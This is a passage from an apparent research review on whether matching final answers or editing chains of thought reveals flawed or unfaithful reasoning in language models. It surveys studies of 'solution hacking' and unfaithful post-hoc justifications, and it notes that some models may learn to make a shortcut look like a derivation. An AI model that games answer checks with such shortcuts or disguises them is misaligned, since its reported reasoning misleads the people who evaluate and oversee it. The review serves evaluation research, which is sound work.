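Repair is probably common when a model can handle the problem and uncommon when the error reflects something it doesn't understand. This would explain why the result differs from the observation by Iwase and colleagues that regeneration typically doesn't repair flawed reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that the models had solved, while Iwase and colleagues were describing chains that had ended in wrong answers, whose errors the model had already failed to correct once.

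### Questions with few possible answers

When a question has only a few possible answers, even a bad method will often give the right one. Suppose the question is whether 12/24 is less than 1. Striking out the 2s gives the wrong value, 1/4, but still leads to the correct answer, "yes". The regenerated answer will also be "yes", whether the model repeats the mistake or divides properly. Asking for the exact value would expose the error, at least if the model used the proper method the second time.

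Counting questions can have the same weakness. One problem in *Curing "Miracle Steps"* asks how many pairs of positive real numbers (a, b) satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. The answer is one, the pair a = 1/2 and b = 1. Three leading models of 2025 gave flawed solutions that ended in this answer:

- Claude 4 Sonnet found the pair by trial, tried a few alternatives without success, and declared it the only one.
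- GPT-5 ignored the possibility of a zero denominator while simplifying.
- o4-mini made a mistake in a substitution.

A comparison of any two of these solutions would give a match, although their flaws have nothing in common.

With so few possible answers, even a model that simply guesses will often match by chance, as described earlier.

### How a match can still be indirect evidence

The ways flawed reasoning can reach the reference answer suggest that it may do so at a different rate from valid reasoning. If it does so less often, a match is some evidence that the reasoning is valid, even though the check compares only final answers.

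In an invented example, 80 of 100 chains with correct answers are valid and match 95 percent of the time, while the other 20 are flawed and match 85 percent of the time. On average, 76 valid chains and 17 flawed ones match, so the flawed share falls from 20 percent before the check to 18.3 percent (17/93) among the matches. Three of the seven mismatches, or 43 percent, are flawed. A mismatch would be a better reason than a match to inspect the reasoning, but most of the flawed chains would match.

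The check would cut the flawed share from 20 to 10 percent only if flawed chains matched about 42 percent of the time. It could also raise the share from 20 to 21.4 percent if flawed chains relied on memorized answers and matched 98 percent of the time while valid ones matched 90 percent.

Repeating the check removes more flawed chains only if some of them match on one try and fail on another. If each valid chain has a 95 percent chance of matching on every try and each flawed chain an 85 percent chance, keeping only the chains that match four times out of four lowers the flawed share to 13.8 percent. But the averages would be the same if 76 of the 80 valid chains and 17 of the 20 flawed ones always matched and the rest never did. The flawed share would then stay at 18.3 percent however often the software repeated the check. Striking out the sixes could easily be one of the flaws that always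 match, since both the false rule and the proper method lead to 1/4.

These figures apply only to chains with correct answers. For a new question, a match can also raise the probability of a valid chain by raising the probability of a correct answer. With GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience, a match raised the probability of a correct answer from 0.34 to 0.60 in the earlier calculation. If 80 percent of chains with correct answers were valid, and the flawed ones matched as often as the valid ones, the probability of a valid chain would rise from 0.27 to 0.48. All of this increase would come from screening out wrong answers, and a fifth of the correct answers that passed would still rest on flawed reasoning.

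### What researchers would need to measure

No published study appears to have measured reproduction rates separately for valid and flawed chains with correct answers. Iwase and colleagues come closest, but they separate chains by whether the answer is correct, not by whether the reasoning is valid. They describe prefix consistency as a behavioral signal and leave open why correct answers recur more often.

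Their data can still limit how much a match could reveal about the reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 95.5 percent of its correct answers on AIME, so only 45 of every 1,000 chains with correct answers would fail to match. Suppose, again as an invented figure, that 200 of the 1,000 were flawed. Even if all 45 mismatches came from flawed chains, 155 of the 955 matches, or 16.2 percent, would still be flawed. On FrontierScience, the same model reproduced only 66 percent of its correct answers. The 340 mismatches per 1,000 could include all 200 flawed chains, so the overall rate there doesn't show that any flawed chain would match.

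A direct test would have experts label chains with correct answers as valid or flawed, then have a model regenerate each chain several times from the same relative position. It should compare chains that answer the same question, because a pooled comparison could show a lower match rate for flawed chains only because they come from harder questions. Wang, Yang and colleagues found flawed solutions with correct answers more often on harder benchmarks, and models also reproduce correct answers less often on harder questions. The test would need roughly 140 independent chains of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between match rates of 95 and 85 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level.

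Ruan and colleagues state that a match cannot detect flawed reasoning behind a correct answer. This is strictly true of any two chains with the same pair of answers, but match rates could still differ between valid and flawed chains. Nobody seems to have tested whether they do. Until someone does, a match on a correct answer gives no established reason to think that the reasoning behind it is sound.

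## How often is a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning?

Researchers have checked by hand how often language models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning since at least 2022, when Google introduced Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematics. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) inspected the 62-billion-parameter version's solutions to 100 random questions from MATH, 20 from each of its five difficulty levels. They estimated that 8 percent of the model's correct answers came with incorrect or incomplete reasoning. The estimate was 30 percent at the hardest level, but it was based on at most 20 solutions.

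Later studies have put the share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning anywhere from 3 to almost 70 percent. They used different models and problems, and defined flaws differently. The share matters here because matching final answers may accept most of these flawed solutions.

### Models, datasets and repeated sampling

Wang, Yang and colleagues had annotators read solutions step by step. The solutions came from Meta's Llama 3 models and from Qwen2.5-Math, a family that Alibaba trained for mathematics. The problems came from MATH, three years of AIME, and Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. In most experiments, a model wrote up to 256 solutions to a problem, and a reward model (a second model that scores solutions) helped pick one for the annotators. The rates therefore cover only the selected solutions.

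Most of these rates appear only in charts, but the paper gives exact figures for two small Qwen models on AIME. Annotators found flawed reasoning behind 25.9 percent of correct answers from a model whose training rewarded only correct final answers, and behind 16.0 percent from the standard version. Based on the two models' accuracy, these percentages correspond to 7 of 27 and 4 of 25 correct solutions. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

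For the largest Qwen model, the share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning rose from MATH to AIME and again to Omni-MATH. On AIME, the general-purpose Llama models had higher shares than the models specialized for math. Even the smallest Qwen model had a lower share than Llama-3.1-70B, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors. One flawed solution to a contest problem lists seven steps, such as deriving a formula and then simplifying it, but carries out none of them before stating the correct answer, 245.

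Drawing more samples raised accuracy whether or not flawed solutions counted as correct, but it didn't close the gap between the two figures. The gap was larger for Pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N samples has the correct answer. With enough attempts, a model will sometimes reach a correct answer by luck, and Pass@N counts that as a success.

Minerva also reached some correct answers through flawed reasoning. Its 62-billion-parameter version produced at least one correct answer in 256 samples on 84.5 percent of MATH problems. Where only one sample was correct and the majority vote was wrong, Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that 30 percent of the correct samples had flawed reasoning. Such answers rarely recur when the problem is solved again from scratch, so checking that final answers match might screen out some of them.

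Wang, Yang and colleagues also examined a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which generates a long chain of thought before writing up a solution. The annotators read only the write-ups. Of the 69 write-ups with correct answers, 2 (about 3 percent) contained errors, and in both cases the preceding thinking was correct. Many of the others left out crucial details, which made them hard to check. Leaving out an essential step counted as a flaw for the other models, but the 3 percent seems to cover only outright errors, so it doesn't show that reasoning models are much more reliable.

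### A set of questions chosen for flawed successes

*Curing "Miracle Steps"* tested four leading models of 2025 on a challenge set of 32 questions. Each model answered each question once, and human annotators judged the reasoning:

| Model | Correct answers | Flawed among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 13.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 29.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26 | 11 | 42.3% |
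| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48.0% |

These rates apply only to this set of questions, and the four models would probably have lower rates on ordinary ones. A small baseline model tried each question 32 times, and the researchers kept a question only if the model answered correctly at least once and used flawed reasoning every time it did. Each question therefore has at least one flawed route to the correct answer, and a valid route may be hard to find.

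The samples are also small, so GPT-5's 4 out of 29 is compatible with a true rate from about 4 to 32 percent on questions of this kind. o4-mini tended to write very short solutions, which the annotators sometimes struggled to assess, and missing steps may have raised its count.

The same paper gives a less selective figure for the baseline model, a version of Qwen3-4B whose training rewarded only correct final answers. To test an automatic judge, human annotators labeled 403 of the model's correct answers on four mathematics benchmarks and found flawed reasoning in 152 (38 percent). The rate again depended heavily on the problems. In the combined labels for this model and a version trained with rubric rewards, 14 percent of correct answers on MATH had flawed reasoning, compared with 53 percent on OlympiadBench, another set of olympiad-level problems.

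### Solution hacking

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, the most detailed study of newer models, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined a slightly different question, whether a model had used the skill that a problem is supposed to test. They define **solution hacking** as reaching a correct answer while replacing that skill, at an essential step, with a shortcut. Typical shortcuts are searching numerically for a value, stopping an enumeration at the first candidate that fits, and guessing a formula or answer and then checking it.

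Three questions decide whether a solution is a hack:

- Does the shortcut replace an essential step that the problem is meant to test?
- Does it bypass the skill, instead of exercising it in a different way?
- Does the reasoning fail to establish the answer, showing only that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

The same technique can be acceptable in one solution and a hack in another, and a solution isn't a hack just because it differs from the reference solution. Suppose a chemistry problem asks for the identity of a metal salt. Ren and colleagues call a solution clean when the model derives an equation for the unknown masses, then tries iron, checks all the conditions and uses the equation to rule out other metals. In their contrasting example, a model recalls thallium sulfate and confirms that it is 81 percent metal by mass, but doesn't rule out thallium carbonate (87 percent) or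 thallium nitrate (77 percent) because it never calculates their figures.

### The expert labels and the detector

To create a standard for judging solutions, the researchers collected answers by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. An AI auditor checked them first. The researchers then drew 300 solutions, 107 that the auditor had flagged and 193 that it hadn't, and gave them to experts with PhDs without revealing the auditor's verdicts. One expert labeled each solution and later reviewed the label.

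The experts classed 35.2 percent of the solutions as hacks, but the researchers had deliberately included many suspicious solutions, so this isn't a general rate. Only one expert labeled each solution, so the labels don't show how often two experts would agree.

For the main measurements, Ren and colleagues used a detector in which the same three models voted on each solution. If one of the three had written the solution, it did not vote, and the other two both had to vote for a hack. Measured against the expert labels, the detector found 63 of 103 hacks (61 percent recall) and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions (17 percent).

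Ren and colleagues conclude that all their rates are lower bounds, because the detector missed more hacks than it falsely reported. That is true of the labeled sample, but it depends on how common hacks are. If their true share is h and the error rates stay the same, the detector reports

0.61h + 0.17(1 − h)

For h = 0.35, this gives about 0.32, a slight undercount. For h = 0.10, it gives about 0.21, more than twice the true share. The two kinds of error cancel out when h is about 0.30, and below that the detector overcounts.

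The error rates probably don't stay the same, however. The detector flagged only 2.2 percent of solutions to easy problems, which would be impossible with a false-alarm rate of 17 percent. Ordinary clean solutions may look less suspicious than those in the labeled sample. A separate correction for the selective sampling raised the first auditor's estimates for the three models in every subject. The published rates are therefore plausibly too low on hard problems, but they aren't guaranteed lower bounds for every model and subject.

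### Rates by difficulty and by model

The researchers sorted problems into three groups by difficulty. The detector flagged 2.2 percent of solutions in the easy group, which contained textbook problems and the easiest levels of MATH. It flagged 28.3 percent in the middle group, which contained contest problems, and 37.4 percent in the hardest group, which contained expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

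These are shares of all solutions, including those with wrong answers. A hack by definition has a correct answer, but the judges did not see the reference answers and flagged any shortcut they found. In the easy group, 89.1 percent of answers were correct, so at most about 2.5 percent of the correct answers were hacks. The paper gives no corresponding figures for the two harder groups.

Part of the increase with difficulty comes from the choice of models. Only stronger models answered the easy problems, while the harder groups also included weak ones such as GPT-4.1. When Ren and colleagues counted only the strongest current version in each model family, the rates still rose steeply, from 2.2 to 16.1 to 26.3 percent. But difficulty doesn't fully explain the differences in rates. PHYBench, a hard set of physics problems, had a rate of 16 percent, compared with 42 percent for mathematics in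 HLE. The researchers suggest that whole numbers are easier to guess and check than the formulas PHYBench asks for.

For the contest and HLE problems, the paper also reports the share of each model's correct answers that the detector flagged. This share ranged from 8.2 to 44.1 percent across eleven models. The table shows seven of those models.

| Model | Accuracy | Flagged, all solutions | Flagged, correct answers |
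|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 22.0% | 21.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 14.1% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 20.9% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 50.3% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% |

The last two columns can show quite different trends. From Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8, the flagged share of all solutions nearly doubled, while the flagged share of correct answers rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so most of the additional shortcuts must have led to wrong answers.

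The highest and lowest shares warrant some caution. GPT-4.1 answered only about 34 problems correctly, so its 44.1 percent represents about 15 solutions. Gemini's 8.2 percent may be low partly because its solutions had only two judges, who both had to agree, whereas two votes out of three were enough for Kimi-K3. For nine of the eleven models, the share was between 8 and 24 percent, so the 20 percent assumed in earlier examples is realistic for hard problems.

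The test for correct answers also affects these figures. It accepted any number within 5 percent of the reference answer, so 104 would pass if the reference were 100. A flawed derivation that narrowly misses the correct value can therefore count as a correct answer with flawed reasoning, while a stricter test would mark the answer wrong.

### Telling models not to take shortcuts

Ren and colleagues then added instructions that discouraged shortcuts and let the model decline to answer if it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. They tested four versions on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using contest and HLE problems. The strictest version required the model to name its method in advance, avoid all the listed shortcuts, and mark each key step as derived or guessed. A milder version explained the grading rule but allowed exhaustive enumeration when a problem required it.

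| Instruction | Accuracy | Flagged, all solutions | Correct and not flagged | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Milder version | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Strictest version | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

The strictest version lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Flagged solutions accounted for 4.8 points of this and unflagged ones for 3.4, so about two-fifths of the lost correct answers had apparently sound reasoning. The cost varied between models. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 16.2 points of accuracy, half of them from unflagged solutions, while Gemini lost only 3.3 points, nearly all from flagged ones. (The paper's introduction reports a larger effect for "a challenging mathematics subset", with accuracy falling from 50.6 to 37.3 percent. The detailed results for mathematics show a drop from 52.8 to 44.0 percent.)

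Ren and colleagues argue that the models could not solve the problems properly, because banning shortcuts mostly led them to decline to answer rather than produce more clean solutions. This is reasonable for the hardest problems, but a model might also decline a problem it could solve because declining is easier. On contest mathematics, where the problems were more manageable for the models, one of the other versions raised the share of correct and unflagged answers from 51.9 to 56.2 percent, so at least some of the earlier shortcuts there were unnecessary.

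The milder instruction seems the better choice in practice because it nearly halved the flagged share without reducing the share of clean correct answers. But the instructions and the judges' criteria came from the same expert labels, and some models may have learned from the instruction how to make a shortcut look like a derivation.

### Invalid, incomplete and off-target reasoning

One of the paper's examples shows that a hack can be logically sound. The problem gives a 32-digit number N, the product of six consecutive primes, and asks for the primes. The model calculates the sixth root of N, about 200,162, and looks for primes close to it. It then multiplies candidate sequences until one gives N. Ren and colleagues say this meets all three of their criteria, because the model only confirms that its candidate matches the product.

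But in this problem, matching the product is enough. Every whole number greater than 1 has exactly one prime factorization, so if six primes multiply to N, no other set of primes can. The same method works for 1,001. Its cube root is just over 10, and the nearby primes 7, 11 and 13 multiply to 1,001, so they must be its prime factors. As long as the model's primality tests and multiplication are right, its solution proves the answer is correct, so it doesn't meet the third criterion for a hack.

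The solution may still bypass the skill the problem was meant to test. The paper mentions an intended derivation from number theory but doesn't describe it. Estimating the size of the primes and searching nearby is arguably a natural approach, and a teacher might accept it depending on the purpose of the exercise. A teacher who rejected it would be objecting to the method rather than the logic.

Three different faults are therefore involved in these studies:

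- **Invalid** reasoning depends on a false claim or an unsound step. In one solution that an expert rejected, the model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, although it equals 23² × 1,867.
- **Incomplete** reasoning leaves out something that the conclusion needs. The thallium solution is an example, since its one calculation is correct but other salts remain possible.
- **Off-target** reasoning establishes the answer without using the skill that the problem is meant to test, as in the search for six primes.

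A solution with a correct answer counts as flawed only if its reasoning is invalid or incomplete. Off-target reasoning matters when measuring a particular ability, but someone who only needs the six primes can rely on that solution.

Lewkowycz and colleagues counted invalid and incomplete reasoning, as did Wang, Yang and colleagues. The boundary between invalid and incomplete reasoning isn't always clear. One model had to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic ax² + bx + c that stays between −1 and 1 on an interval. It found a quadratic that gives 17, the correct maximum, but never showed that no other quadratic gives a larger value. Wang, Yang and colleagues class this as a logical error, though it could equally be classed as an incomplete proof.

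Their rule that annotators may ignore harmless slips also leaves room for judgment. In another of their examples, a model needs the whole-number part of a quantity and calculates the quantity as 3.318 instead of 3.847. The answer is 3 either way, but they still list the solution as flawed. *Curing "Miracle Steps"* also counts harmless errors as flaws, along with invalid and incomplete reasoning. If harmless errors were as common among the 152 flawed solutions by its baseline model as in the paper's classification (15 of 131), leaving them out would lower the rate from 38 to about 33 percent.

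Ren and colleagues combine all three faults in their published rates, so readers can't tell exactly how many of the flagged solutions were invalid or incomplete. Their formal definition of a hack requires that the reasoning fail to establish the answer, which should exclude solutions that are merely off-target. However, their instructions to the judges begin by defining a hack only as replacing the expected derivation.

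Purely off-target solutions are probably a minority. Numerical search and enumeration, the shortcuts most likely to establish an answer, made up about 16 percent of flagged solutions in mathematics and less than 6 percent in physics and chemistry. Most of the rest involved a guessed formula or answer, which usually leaves a gap in the argument. These figures are only a rough guide because the first auditor and the experts often chose different categories for the same solution.

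### Counting every wrong step

Some researchers look for errors in individual steps. *ProcessBench* (2024) reports at least one wrong step in 32.2 percent of solutions with correct answers on OlympiadBench and 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH. Ren and colleagues ran a similar step checker on 226 solutions with correct answers. It found errors in 85 percent of the hacked solutions, but also in 53 percent of the clean ones. It missed the other 15 percent of hacked solutions because each step was correct on its own.

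Step counts are even harder to interpret for reasoning models, which often try an approach and drop it. An error in the text is a flaw in the argument only if the conclusion depends on it. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of the structure of long reasoning texts, found that most errors played no part in deriving the final answer, and many belonged to attempts that the model abandoned.

Some of the highest rates come from automatic judges. *FAPO* (2025) used the model Qwen3-32B to flag unreliable reasoning and found it in 20 to 40 percent of solutions with correct answers, depending on the model that wrote them. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored the reasoning in each solution and counted scores below 0.8 as flawed. By this measure, 50 to 69 percent of correct outputs from three small models had flawed reasoning.

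Those models had high rates even on GSM8K's grade-school problems, at 44 to 63 percent. These rates may be higher than the 2.2 percent that Ren and colleagues found on easy problems partly because the models are weak, but they also depend on the cutoff used. The model with the highest rate also wrote the longest solutions, which gave it more chances to lose points. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that even GPT-4o was unreliable at recognizing solutions that reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning, so rates from automatic judges deserve less weight than those from human readers.

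### The published rates compared

All rates in the table are shares of correct answers, except where it says otherwise.

| Study | Date | Sample | What counted as flawed | Who judged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewkowycz and colleagues | June 2022 | 100 MATH questions, Minerva 62B | Invalid or incomplete reasoning | The researchers | 8%; 30% at the hardest level |
| *ProcessBench* | December 2024 | Solutions to olympiad-level problems | Any erroneous step | Annotators | 32.2% and 51.8% on two benchmarks |
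| *Curing "Miracle Steps"* | October 2025 | 403 correct answers, Qwen3-4B | Invalid or incomplete reasoning, including harmless errors | Human annotators | 38% |
| *Curing "Miracle Steps"* | October 2025 | 32 questions chosen for flawed successes, four leading models | The same | Human annotators | 13.8% to 48.0% by model |
| *FAPO* | October 2025 | Correct solutions from several models | Unreliable reasoning | Qwen3-32B | 20% to 40% |
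| Wang, Yang and colleagues | November 2025 | AIME, two small Qwen models | Invalid or incomplete reasoning | Human annotators | 16.0% and 25.9% |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | November 2025 | AIME, 69 write-ups by a reasoning model | Apparently only outright errors | Human annotators | 2.9% |
| *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* | January 2026 | Three small models, three benchmarks | Reasoning score below 0.8 | Automatic score | 50% to 69% by model |
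| Ren and colleagues | August 2026 | Contest and HLE problems, eleven models | Shortcut in place of the tested skill | Panel of language models | 8.2% to 44.1% by model |
| Ren and colleagues | August 2026 | Easy, contest and HLE problems | The same | Panel of language models | 2.2%, 28.3% and 37.4% of all solutions |

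## When is an unchanged answer a bad sign?

Final-answer match counts an unchanged answer in a chain's favor. Many tests of faithfulness count it against the chain. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives a typical scoring rule. Software replaces the whole chain with three dots and has the model answer again. The chain's faithfulness score is then

F = I(y′ ≠ y)

where y is the answer after the original chain, y′ is the answer after the dots, and I has the same meaning as in the formula for final-answer match. This score is exactly one minus a final-answer match.

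The two readings can both be right because they apply to different experiments. Suppose software deletes the last quarter of a chain. If the model is allowed to write a new ending, a match suggests that its answer is stable. If it has to answer at once, a match suggests that the answer didn't depend on the missing quarter.

### Two edits to the same step

In the egg problem, a sound chain reads "16 − 3 − 4 = 9, so 9 eggs remain" and then multiplies 9 by 2 to get 18. A researcher could reword the first step or make it false, then let the model finish from the edited text.

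| Edit | Answer stays at 18 | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning: "Janet has nine eggs left to sell" | The answer is probably stable | The answer may depend on the wording, or may simply vary between runs |
| False: "so 10 eggs remain" | The written step may not have determined the answer, or the model may have noticed the error | The model probably used the step, especially if the new answer is 20 |

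Final-answer match is 1 in both cases where the answer stays at 18, so interpreting the score requires knowing which edit the researcher made.

Some answers change even without an edit. If an untouched chain leads to a different answer 20 percent of the time and the false version does so 35 percent of the time, the edit accounts for 15 percentage points. Large edits should also change more answers than small ones, whatever the model relies on, so *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) compares only edits of equal strength.

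The hardest case to interpret is a false step followed by the original answer. After "so 10 eggs remain", the model could continue in several ways:

- "Wait, 16 − 3 − 4 is 9, so she earns 9 × 2 = $18." The model has read the step and openly corrected it.
- "She earns 9 × 2 = $18." The model has corrected the step silently, and the text now contradicts itself.
- "She earns 10 × 2 = $18." The answer must have come from somewhere other than the written calculation.

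All of these score 1 for a match. Only the open correction leaves a text that explains the answer.

### The original tests

Researchers at Anthropic introduced several of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chains were short, averaging four sentences.

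In **early answering**, the model had to answer immediately from a chain cut off after each sentence in turn. In **adding mistakes**, another model rewrote one sentence to include an error, and the original model continued from there. In **paraphrasing**, another model reworded the opening of the chain without seeing the question, and the original model continued from the reworded text.

One question says that 30 percent of a population own a TV, and that 24 percent of those own at least four. The original chain multiplies the two and gets 7.2 percent. When the edited chain gave the second figure as 20 percent, the model calculated 6 percent. That wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67 percent. The original answer, 7.2 percent, was slightly closer to 6. If the model had chosen it, the test would have recorded an unchanged answer even though the model had followed the false step.

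The table gives results for four of the eight sets. Each change score is roughly the share of answers that differed from the original, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or edited the chain.

| Questions | Change score, early answering | Change score, adding mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
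| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On ARC Easy, the model could answer 96 percent of the questions without writing any reasoning, so its answers had little reason to change. This shows that the model didn't need the steps, but they could still accurately describe how it reached the answer. Lanham and colleagues likewise note that post-hoc reasoning, which is written after the conclusion is settled, can be faithful, and that other reasoning can be unfaithful. They also had no independent way to observe the model's internal process and check their tests against it.

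Paraphrasing the reasoning tested whether its exact wording carried hidden information that helped the model. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all the sets, which suggests that it didn't. But the comparison was of average accuracy, not individual answers, so some answers may have changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, cancelling out in the average.

One study of model size measured the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, applied this measure to three families of open models. A model that favors one answer letter will often repeat its answer for that reason alone, so they divided the score by the share of questions on which the model chose the same letter after they shuffled the options. The adjusted score was closely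 related to accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship), which made them doubt that it measures faithfulness.

The adjustment itself creates part of that relationship. It divides a model's score by how often the model picks the same letter after the options are reordered. A model that always picks A has its score divided by 1. A model that is always right picks the same letter only about a quarter of the time when there are four options, so its score is multiplied by about four. Without the adjustment, the score was almost unrelated to accuracy (R² = 0.025). Their doubt is still reasonable, because a model that already knows an answer will give it with or without reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found that answers to addition problems matched more often when the sums were easier or the model was larger.

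### An answer that survives while the reasoning degrades

An unchanged answer after a harmless edit can also be misleading. MATCHA, the method behind the earlier balloon example, searches for small changes to a question that leave the model's answer correct but spoil its reasoning. Jiang and colleagues published it in May 2025 and tested it on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

One version inserts random tokens into the question, up to a fifth of its length. It then calculates which of them most influence the reasoning relative to the answer, and replaces those with more disruptive ones. A judge model rejects replacements that change the meaning of the question. The other version leaves the text unchanged and slightly alters the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model.

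An attempt succeeds if the answer is still correct but GPT-3.5 judges the reasoning wrong. Averaged over three datasets, the success rate ranged from 3.7 to 13.7 percent for inserted tokens and from 5.8 to 15.2 percent for altered embeddings, depending on the model.

Of the GSM8K questions that Llama-3-8B originally answered correctly, the inserted tokens made the answer wrong in 46.3 percent. They made only the reasoning wrong in 14.7 percent, and both the answer and the reasoning stayed correct in 39.0 percent. So about 27 percent (14.7 / 53.7) of the answers that stayed correct came with reasoning that the judge rejected.

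That figure needs some discounting, because unoptimized random tokens already succeeded 10.0 percent of the time and human annotators agreed with the judge only about 80 percent of the time. The models also had to answer before reasoning, so the rates may not carry over to models that reason first. In this format, Llama-3-8B answered only 16.1 percent of the GSM8K questions correctly to begin with.

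### Agreement with human labels

Researchers need chains labeled as faithful or unfaithful to check whether answer-change tests identify the unfaithful ones. *FaithCoT-Bench*, published in October 2025, provides over 1,000 labeled chains by four models on questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two experts labeled each chain. They couldn't observe the model's internal process either, so they looked for visible signs such as skipped steps or arguments for only one of the options. For nearly 58 percent of the chains they labeled unfaithful, the reason was gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps, which are closer to failures of validity than of faithfulness.

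The benchmark compares the tests with the labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The table summarizes the results for the 16 combinations of model and question set. In each test, an unchanged answer counts as a sign of unfaithfulness.

| Edit | Lowest kappa | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding mistakes | −0.15 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrasing | −0.17 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
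| Removing steps | −0.16 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Early answering | −0.15 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Shuffling the options | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.23 |

On average, even the best of these tests was much closer to chance than to agreement with the experts. Paraphrasing here also differs from Lanham and colleagues' test of the same name. The rewording may distort or reverse a step's meaning, so it should be grouped with the false edits in the egg example.

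*FaithCoT-Bench* attributes the weak results to edits to steps that the answer doesn't depend on. That would explain why adding mistakes did best in algebra, where each step usually feeds into the next. But the kappa of 0.54 in algebra was for Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen2.5-7B had only 0.11 on the same questions. Prompting a language model to judge the whole chain worked better, with kappas between 0.30 and 0.67 on the logic and algebra questions.

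### Wrong answers and unfaithful chains

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, July 2026) re-analyzed the benchmark's released data and found that the labels are closely tied to whether the answer is correct. Of the 340 unfaithful chains, 233 (69 percent) ended in a wrong answer, compared with 281 of the 963 faithful chains (29 percent). A score that calls every chain with a wrong answer unfaithful would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.5 + (0.69 − 0.29) / 2 = 0.70, with unfaithful chains as the positive cases.

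On the 633 chains with every measure available, this score reached 0.696, and none of the purpose-built metrics did better. GPT-4o-mini, judging all 1,303 labeled chains without seeing the reference answers, reached 0.782, compared with 0.703 for incorrectness. Incorrectness isn't a usable detector because it requires the reference answer, but it shows how well a metric can appear to do just by picking out wrong answers.

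The exact figure depends on the version of the data. In the benchmark's own paper, 204 of 389 unfaithful chains and 189 of 794 faithful ones have wrong answers, which would give incorrectness an AUROC of only 0.64. The experts may also have known which answers were wrong when they judged the reasoning, which could have strengthened the link between wrong answers and unfaithfulness.

Angdembay and colleagues then analyzed chains with correct and wrong answers separately, so that a detector could not score better just by recognizing wrong answers. Among chains with wrong answers, no metric did detectably better than chance, although the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect. The judge, however, scored 0.679 on those chains and 0.830 on chains with correct answers.

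The step-removal metric deletes one reasoning step at a time and averages the change in the probability of the final answer. A large change is supposed to indicate faithful reasoning, but among correct answers the average change was 0.230 for faithful chains and 0.405 for unfaithful ones. The metric's AUROC was 0.333, well below chance, so little change in the answer's probability was a mildly good sign.

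Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem fills in the missing step, whereas a model relying on a made-up justification no longer reaches the same answer when part of that justification is removed. They found the same reversal in a separate experiment, in which models had switched to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. This supports their explanation less than it seems to, because the comparison chains came from problems the models had solved unaided, where a missing step should matter least.

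### Sufficient or necessary?

Removing a step tests whether the answer needs that step, not whether the chain is enough to produce the answer. Anyone who follows the textbook chain for the egg problem gets 18, so the chain is sufficient. But if the model also answers 18 when three dots replace the chain, the chain wasn't necessary for that answer.

Forward consistency, a test in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (Ikram, Huang and colleagues, 2026), measures sufficiency in chains that lead to wrong answers. The researchers wanted realistic examples of students' errors for training and testing AI tutors. The test hides the final answer of a flawed solution and instructs a model to continue the solution without correcting anything. The solution passes if the model reaches the student's wrong answer. A chain that says 13 eggs remain should pass if the student's answer was 26.

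The forward-consistency test can expose reasoning written to fit an answer. In one example, a student answered 4 to a problem about plastic spoons whose correct answer is 10, and Claude Sonnet 4 had to invent reasoning that would lead to 4. It set up the right equation, got 10, and then subtracted 6 without a valid reason, so nothing before the last step supports 4. Of 26,584 invented solutions, 67.3 percent received the top score for realism from a judge model, but only 42.9 percent passed the test.

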